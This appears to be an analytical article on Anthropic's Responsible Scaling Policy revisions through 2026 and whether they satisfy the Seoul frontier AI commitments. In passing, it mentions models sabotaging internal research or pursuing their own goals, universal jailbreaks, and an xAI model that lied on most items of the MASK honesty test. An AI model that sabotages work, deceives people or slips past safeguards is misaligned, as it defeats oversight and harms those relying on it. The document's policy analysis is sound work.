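In the same revision, Anthropic dropped its general promise to define the tests for each safety level before developing models at the level below. It said in the changelog that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", so the promise would add needless complexity. Instead, it promised to reconsider all the thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Anthropic mentioned the new promise in the summary on its website, but not the one it replaced.

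Anthropic first told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. After publication, it added that the current RSP contained capability thresholds for ASL-4. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher writing in a personal capacity, said the claim that ASL-4 was undefined was false. He wrote that staff had tested Opus 4 against CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4 before release and published the evaluations in its system card, the technical report that accompanies a model.

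He was right about CBRN-4. His other example, AI R&D-4, does not support his point, because despite its number it calls for ASL-3 security, along with a written case that Anthropic has dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. Only CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5 lead to ASL-4. Obsolete also made a narrower argument, which is stronger than its headline. Anthropic had originally promised that, before training an ASL-3 model, it would define both the thresholds and the "warning sign evaluations", the tests that would show a model approaching them. The RSP contained the thresholds but not the tests. Evaluations published in a system card on release day give the public the results, but they do not commit the company to a test in advance.

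Anthropic published CBRN-4 less than eight weeks before it released Opus 4, and may well have been training the model already, so outsiders cannot tell whether it met even the part of the 2023 promise that concerned thresholds. But Anthropic had formally replaced that promise by then, so it is more accurate to say that it withdrew a commitment shortly before the commitment would have applied.

The criticism is weaker under the Seoul text. Commitment II requires thresholds, and version 2.1 had more of them than version 2.0. No commitment requires a company to define the next level of danger before reaching the present one. Anthropic also announced the change and gave reasons, as the preamble calls for, although readers had to open the policy's changelog to learn what it had dropped. Its stated reason concerned method, which fits the preamble better than a commercial reason would.

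Anthropic expected the CBRN-4 threshold to require ASL-4 deployment and security standards, but wrote only that it would describe those standards in a future update. It promised to specify the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying any model that reached it. That probably satisfies the loose wording of Commitment III, but it left the public knowing the threshold without knowing what safeguards would follow.

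Obsolete also asked what a commitment meant if Anthropic could revise it. The spokesperson cited the formal procedure for revisions, which involves the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Obsolete replied that the Trust was behind schedule. TIME had reported that the Trust would appoint three of Anthropic's five directors by November 2024, but in May 2025 the company's website listed only four directors. Anthropic had not answered a question about this when the article appeared. The delay weakens the procedure that Anthropic offered as reassurance, but it does not breach Commitment VI.

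### Version 2.2 and the insiders

The other dispute concerned the security of Opus 4's weights. On 14 May, eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard by rewriting a footnote. Under version 2.1, it had promised controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) covers only "basic" insider risk, and defines a basic insider as someone without access to the systems that process model weights. Anyone who has lasting access to those systems, or can request temporary access, counts as a sophisticated insider and is out of scope.

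Anthropic called the revision minor and gave two reasons. For CBRN weapons, it was mainly worried about many people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. The few employees who might be able to steal the weights did not change that risk much. For AI R&D-4, the danger was that models would sabotage work inside the company, which did not depend on theft.

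The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) objected in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* the day after the launch that "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute" was not how safety policies should work. He doubted that the change was small. Anthropic had not explained what counted as a system that processes weights or how many employees could get access to one. If most ways of working with a model counted, the exclusion might apply to a large share of technical staff. It could also weaken protection against outsiders the standard was still meant to stop, since criminal groups often break in by taking over an employee's account.

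Greenblatt also disputed Anthropic's reasons. He argued that thieves might take the weights because they were valuable, and that the model could then spread widely, whatever the thieves wanted it for. In his view, a model able to automate junior researchers could speed up AI development, so its theft by a less careful developer would matter. He added that ASL-3 security had to be good enough for every model up to the next threshold, which Anthropic had set very high. He had some sympathy for the argument about CBRN weapons, but thought the ASL-3 standard plainly inadequate for AI research.

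Greenblatt's more serious suspicion was that Anthropic had been out of compliance. The RSP required ASL-3 security, or an equivalent interim measure, as soon as the company could not rule out that a model needed it. If Anthropic reached that point with Opus 4 before 14 May, and its security met only the later, lower standard, it had broken its own policy for a time. The timing makes the suspicion reasonable but does not prove it. Greenblatt acknowledged that Anthropic might have used temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep up, or that a late security review might have found a gap that it covered in the meantime. He also credited Anthropic with publishing and explaining its changes, and thought that rival models of similar ability had much worse protection.

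This dispute is more relevant to the Seoul commitments than the one over ASL-4, because Commitment III mentions security for unreleased weights. But Commitment III does not specify which thieves a company must keep out, so Anthropic could narrow its standard without breaching the commitment. Unlike the RSP, Commitment IV concerns the risk that remains rather than particular safeguards. If Anthropic was right that insider theft hardly affected the risk, it could have failed its own standard for a few days and still kept the pledge. If Greenblatt was right about the risk, the pledge is less reassuring, but Anthropic still made the assessment itself.

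Disagreement over the footnote continued in a later online exchange. A critic argued that staff at the companies that run Anthropic's data centres could steal the model weights. An Anthropic employee replied that the May revision put this threat out of scope. The critic answered that "insiders" could only reasonably mean Anthropic's own employees and perhaps its contractors.

### Checking conduct from outside

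In a 2026 article, Gallagher, who works with the Midas Project, says the Seoul signatories promised to "maintain and adhere to" their frameworks. The Seoul text is slightly less direct, since Commitment VI binds companies to the first five commitments rather than to their frameworks. Someone must be able to check compliance under either reading, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review led by Bengio and cited by Gallagher, found that outside assessments were still limited. When a company and its critics disagree about what a framework requires, no independent body can resolve the dispute before a model is released.

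How much outsiders can do depends heavily on a commitment's wording. In August 2025, xAI committed not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, arguing that the limit did not apply to coding models. Because xAI had published a number, anyone could see the conflict and judge the excuse. Anthropic's thresholds are more carefully reasoned, but they rarely allow this kind of check.

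Even Anthropic found the thresholds difficult to apply. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it acknowledged that it was becoming harder to rule out AI R&D-4 with confidence. Anthropic later wrote that doing so required judgements "more subjective than we would like". To avoid relying on those judgements alone, it promised to publish sabotage risk reports for future models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This was a reasonable response and went beyond what the RSP required at the time. But the footnote to Commitment II depends on somebody being able to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, and by the end of 2025 Anthropic was struggling to do so for AI R&D-4.

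## 2026: the policy is rewritten while the pledge stands

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy with one that did not include that threshold.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February. Anthropic wrote in version 2.0 that the policy helped satisfy the Seoul commitments. Version 3.0 omits this statement and does not mention Seoul. But Anthropic did not withdraw from the pledge and still lists the commitments on its Transparency Hub.

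### What changed in version 3.0

Anthropic kept the pause commitment in version 2.2 but dropped it in version 3.0. It also divided the safeguards in version 3.0 into measures it plans to take whatever its rivals do and recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The first group includes the existing ASL-3 protections, which Anthropic promised to maintain or improve for models that can help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The second includes most of the stronger safeguards for future models. For models that could help expert teams build weapons far deadlier than COVID-19, Anthropic recommends security at roughly "SL4", a level defined by the research organisation RAND. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the Centre for the Governance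 of AI (GovAI), that SL4 would protect model weights from state-level thieves. For such models, Anthropic itself plans only to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses and to tell policymakers about the most worrying routes to a weapon.

Anthropic also promised two new kinds of document, a Frontier Safety Roadmap and a Risk Report. The roadmap sets public goals for the company's safety work. Anthropic will grade its own progress toward these goals but does not regard them as "hard commitments". The Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses the overall risk from Anthropic's models and explains whether the company thinks the benefits justify that risk.

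### When Anthropic would still delay

Appendix A of the new policy describes two situations in which Anthropic would delay development and deployment. Both involve "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined in version 3.0 as able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one.

In one situation, Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close behind. Anthropic would then delay as needed until it had a strong argument that it had contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. In the other, strong evidence shows that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic would then delay until its own precautions were at least as good as theirs, as far as it could tell.

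Anthropic also promises to make a serious effort to match any individual safeguard a competitor adopts that is significantly better than its own, if it could do so at similar or lower cost, but it will not necessarily delay.

These promises do not cover the case that worries Anthropic most, in which a careless rival is close behind or ahead. Nor does Anthropic promise to delay a model that passes either of the thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, unless the model is also highly capable as the appendix defines it. Anthropic does promise to keep its ASL-3 protections in place, but Williams and Freund note that it is unclear whether it would pause if it could not keep even the promises that do not depend on what competitors do.

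Anthropic softened the appendix in version 3.1, which took effect on 2 April. The current text, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases. Anthropic described this as a clarification, since it had always been free to pause. The addition sets no condition that would oblige the company to stop. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July and was still the latest in mid-November.

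### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. The first, a scientific one, was that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests it could run, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results remained ambiguous. Such studies also took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended.

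The second reason was political. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade governments and other companies to act, but governments had moved slowly and turned their attention to competitiveness and growth. The third reason was that a single company might be unable to meet the requirements for more advanced models. Anthropic cited RAND's judgement that SL5, the level above SL4, is "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have made compliance easy by defining the higher ASLs loosely, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

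In the policy itself, Anthropic combined these points into an argument about collective action. It argued that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one can no longer do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" and denied that the company was making a U-turn.

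Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, was more willing to call it a major change. Williams and Freund report that he described the move away from implied promises to pause unilaterally as the new policy's biggest change. He also thought the old rules gave staff a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force a very costly pause. In his view, nobody yet knew enough to write binding promises that would still be wise years later.

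Anthropic announced the change and gave its reasons at length, as the Seoul preamble requires. The ambiguity of the tests is the kind of reason the preamble was written to cover. Competitors' conduct and the political mood in Washington are not, but they explain more of why the pause commitment was dropped. Ambiguous tests might justify different thresholds or a wider margin of safety, but they don't by themselves justify continuing past a threshold.

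### The charge of broken promises

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, published on his blog on 1 April 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic had broken promises that people had relied on. He accepted that it was better to say so openly than to break them quietly later, and wrote that essentially nobody wanted a senseless pause merely because Anthropic had once promised one. But he objected that the company had gained from the impression of a firm commitment and should now lose some trust. He wrote that from this point there were "no commitments, only statements of intent".

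His best evidence is what Anthropic's staff had told critics. When someone said the pause conditions were unclear, Evan Hubinger had replied that they were "very clear" and quoted the first RSP's passage on pausing. Oliver Habryka, a longstanding critic of the company, said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound Anthropic to the mast. Hubinger maintained that he had said only that the policy was clear about where its lines were, not that they would never move.

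Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports version 3.0, conceded much of the charge. He wrote that the first policy and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they proved to be, and that this showed poor judgement. He also disclosed that staff could see early discussion of something like version 3.0 in January 2025, a month before Anthropic presented the RSP at the Paris summit as its safety plan. Some people inside the company were already reconsidering the approach by then, though the discussion does not show that Anthropic had decided to change it.

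Another critic, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, argued that Anthropic had used its commitments to make the case for voluntary promises at a time when governments were more open to firm regulation. This criticism is also relevant to the Seoul pledge. Thomas answered that the aim had been to show that such promises worked, so that governments could write them into law. Both accounts can be true, but governments will have lost time if the promises then fail.

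Williams and Freund judged the change more favourably, after an initial reaction they called "rather negative". They thought it made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and feared that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the new transparency. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and the competitor clause had always made the promise conditional. They saw three options: keep the commitment and actually pause; keep it and use the clause, which would tempt Anthropic to understate the risk it was adding; or drop it and explain why. They preferred the third. They also thought that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it has.

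### Thresholds and safeguards: Commitments II and III

This argument was about Anthropic's own promises, and neither Williams and Freund nor Mowshowitz discusses the Seoul commitments. On the Hub, Anthropic links the new policy to the commitments but doesn't go through them one by one. Readers therefore have to infer from the two texts whether version 3 still satisfies the pledge.

Commitment II calls for thresholds, and version 3.0 has four: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for sabotage by AI systems with access to sensitive work, and one for automated research. The sabotage threshold fills the gap version 2.0 left on deception. The thresholds no longer cover nuclear and radiological weapons, and Anthropic did not explain why.

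Version 3.0's provisions for crossing a threshold fit the commitment less well. Anthropic recommends that any developer past a threshold make a strong argument for safety, but does not bind itself to do so. It promises instead to explain whether the benefits justify the risks. Under that test, a risk that Commitment II would treat as intolerable could be acceptable if the benefits were large enough.

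Anthropic has also struggled to define a threshold for automated research that can be checked, as the footnote to Commitment II requires, and has revised the threshold twice since February. Under version 3.4, a model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation, in a way that seems likely to accelerate it further.

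Doubling the speed means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, larger training runs and better algorithms each bring a threefold gain in a normal year, or ninefold together (3 × 3). Two such years would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so the threshold requires roughly that much in a single year. Anthropic added in July that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. Outsiders can debate these figures, but to check whether the threshold has been met they would need private data and a judgement about what caused the acceleration. Anthropic admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

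Williams and Freund note that Anthropic no longer promises the written case on misaligned models that the lower AI R&D-4 threshold required, although its Risk Reports may include some of the same material. Chris Painter of METR worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises slowly without any single moment that causes alarm.

Version 3 does better on Commitment III, at least in explaining safeguards. Anthropic had never defined ASL-4, but it now promises specific work for the automated research threshold. This includes keeping central records of all critical AI development, using AI systems to search those records for signs of sabotage or misconduct, and researching much stronger security. But Commitment III concerns safeguards that keep risks within the thresholds, and Anthropic wrote that it could not "make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced".

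### Two readings of Commitment IV

On the stricter reading, Anthropic's policy no longer meets Commitment IV, because no threshold in version 3 unconditionally requires the company not to develop or deploy a model. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer may approve a model that poses a high risk in absolute terms, partly because rivals' models already pose similar risks. Appendix A's promises to delay depend on what competitors do, a condition that Commitment IV does not contain.

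The more generous reading considers the framework as a whole. Anthropic still has one, has explained its changes, and publishes more about its decisions than before. It also has an explicit process in which staff draft the Risk Report, others inside the company criticise it, and the two executives decide. If a comparison with rivals' risks plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Neither had such a vote under version 2.0. Since the competitor clause already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards, a defender could say that the company has only become franker about an existing condition.

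The stricter reading is more convincing for Commitment IV. Version 3 specifies who decides and what they must write down, but not what result would make them stop. It also changes the substance of the policy, not just how frankly Anthropic describes it. As Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic used to start from a high standard that it could lower if rivals were careless. It now starts from a lower standard that it will raise if rivals are careful or far behind. The generous reading is more convincing as a defence of Anthropic's compliance with the rest of the pledge.

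Anthropic's main argument also fits awkwardly with the Seoul commitments. Anthropic says it cannot promise to stop alone, but OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI signed up to Commitment IV on the same day it did. Anthropic could reasonably doubt that they would keep their promise, though it did not make that case in the new policy or the announcement.

None of this shows that Anthropic has trained or deployed a model in breach of the pledge. Anthropic wrote in February that the situation it feared, in which careless rivals pressed ahead while a careful developer paused, had not yet arisen. It could still keep Commitment IV by stopping when the commitment requires it, even though its own policy would not require it to.

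### More openness: Commitments VII and VIII

Anthropic's position on Commitment VII has improved. Risk Reports cover released models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks than those already assessed. If Anthropic finds that it is using such an internal model between reports, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. It may redact trade secrets, as Commitment VII allows, but since July it has had to disclose where it has done so. It published the first report in February and the second on 14 August, within the promised six months.

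One July change, however, narrowed internal access to unredacted reports. Anthropic had promised to share them with all regular-clearance staff, and now promises to share them with at least 200 employees. It said some details were too sensitive to circulate so widely in a growing company. The narrower access matters because Anthropic had relied on staff to object if the public version hid something important.

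Commitment VIII sets a low standard, which Version 3 easily meets. Reviewers must be experts with no financial interest in Anthropic. They must receive a nearly complete report and publish their criticisms, including any criticism of the redactions. Their review would assess Anthropic's reasoning about risk, which the yearly compliance review does not.

But Anthropic must commission such a review only when a report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions. Anthropic said in February that its models did not yet require one, although it was running pilots. Since version 3.2 took effect on 29 April, the Trust has also been able to request a review, and it must approve the reviewers. This is useful because the Trust can act before a model reaches the threshold. Without such a request, Anthropic is largely "grading its own homework", as Williams and Freund put it.

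### The Hub and the law

The Seoul commitments still appear beside the RSP and under risk identification on the Transparency Hub, which Anthropic updated on 23 July 2026. Anthropic has not restored the sentence about "intolerable" risk that it had removed by August 2025.

The Hub's current wording makes the RSP seem closer to the Seoul text than it is in two places. Anthropic writes that its thresholds "map to required security and deployment mitigations", although it had turned most of the stronger mitigations into recommendations five months earlier. It also describes Risk Reports as subject to independent external review without mentioning that this review is conditional.

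Alongside the RSP, Anthropic lists its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published in December 2025 and uses to comply with California's SB 53 and other regulation. The framework covers chemical and biological weapons, sabotage and loss of control. It also covers cyberattacks, nuclear and radiological threats, and harmful manipulation, for which version 3 of the RSP has no thresholds. Anthropic can therefore point to two documents as its safety framework under the pledge, and the Frontier Compliance Framework covers more kinds of risk than the RSP.

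SB 53 provides some of the legal force that the Seoul commitments lack. A large developer must publish a framework and follow it, and the state can seek penalties if it does not. Anthropic cannot remove that duty by revising a voluntary policy. But the law mainly requires transparency. It lets companies choose their own thresholds and does not include the promise in Commitment IV to stop when safeguards fail, which remains voluntary.

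### Other companies' pledges

According to Axios, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 AI Safety Index found that three other Seoul signatories, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had also weakened or dropped commitments to pause. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts" and said it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. The finding fits Williams and Freund's fear that others would follow Anthropic, but it does not show that Anthropic's rewrite caused the other companies' changes.

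Anthropic still came first, with a C+ overall, against a C for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, so a company could be marked down on pausing and still keep its rank through its other work. The panel included several prominent researchers who share the institute's concern about advanced AI. That may have made the grades harsher, but it does not explain why Anthropic ranked above its rivals.
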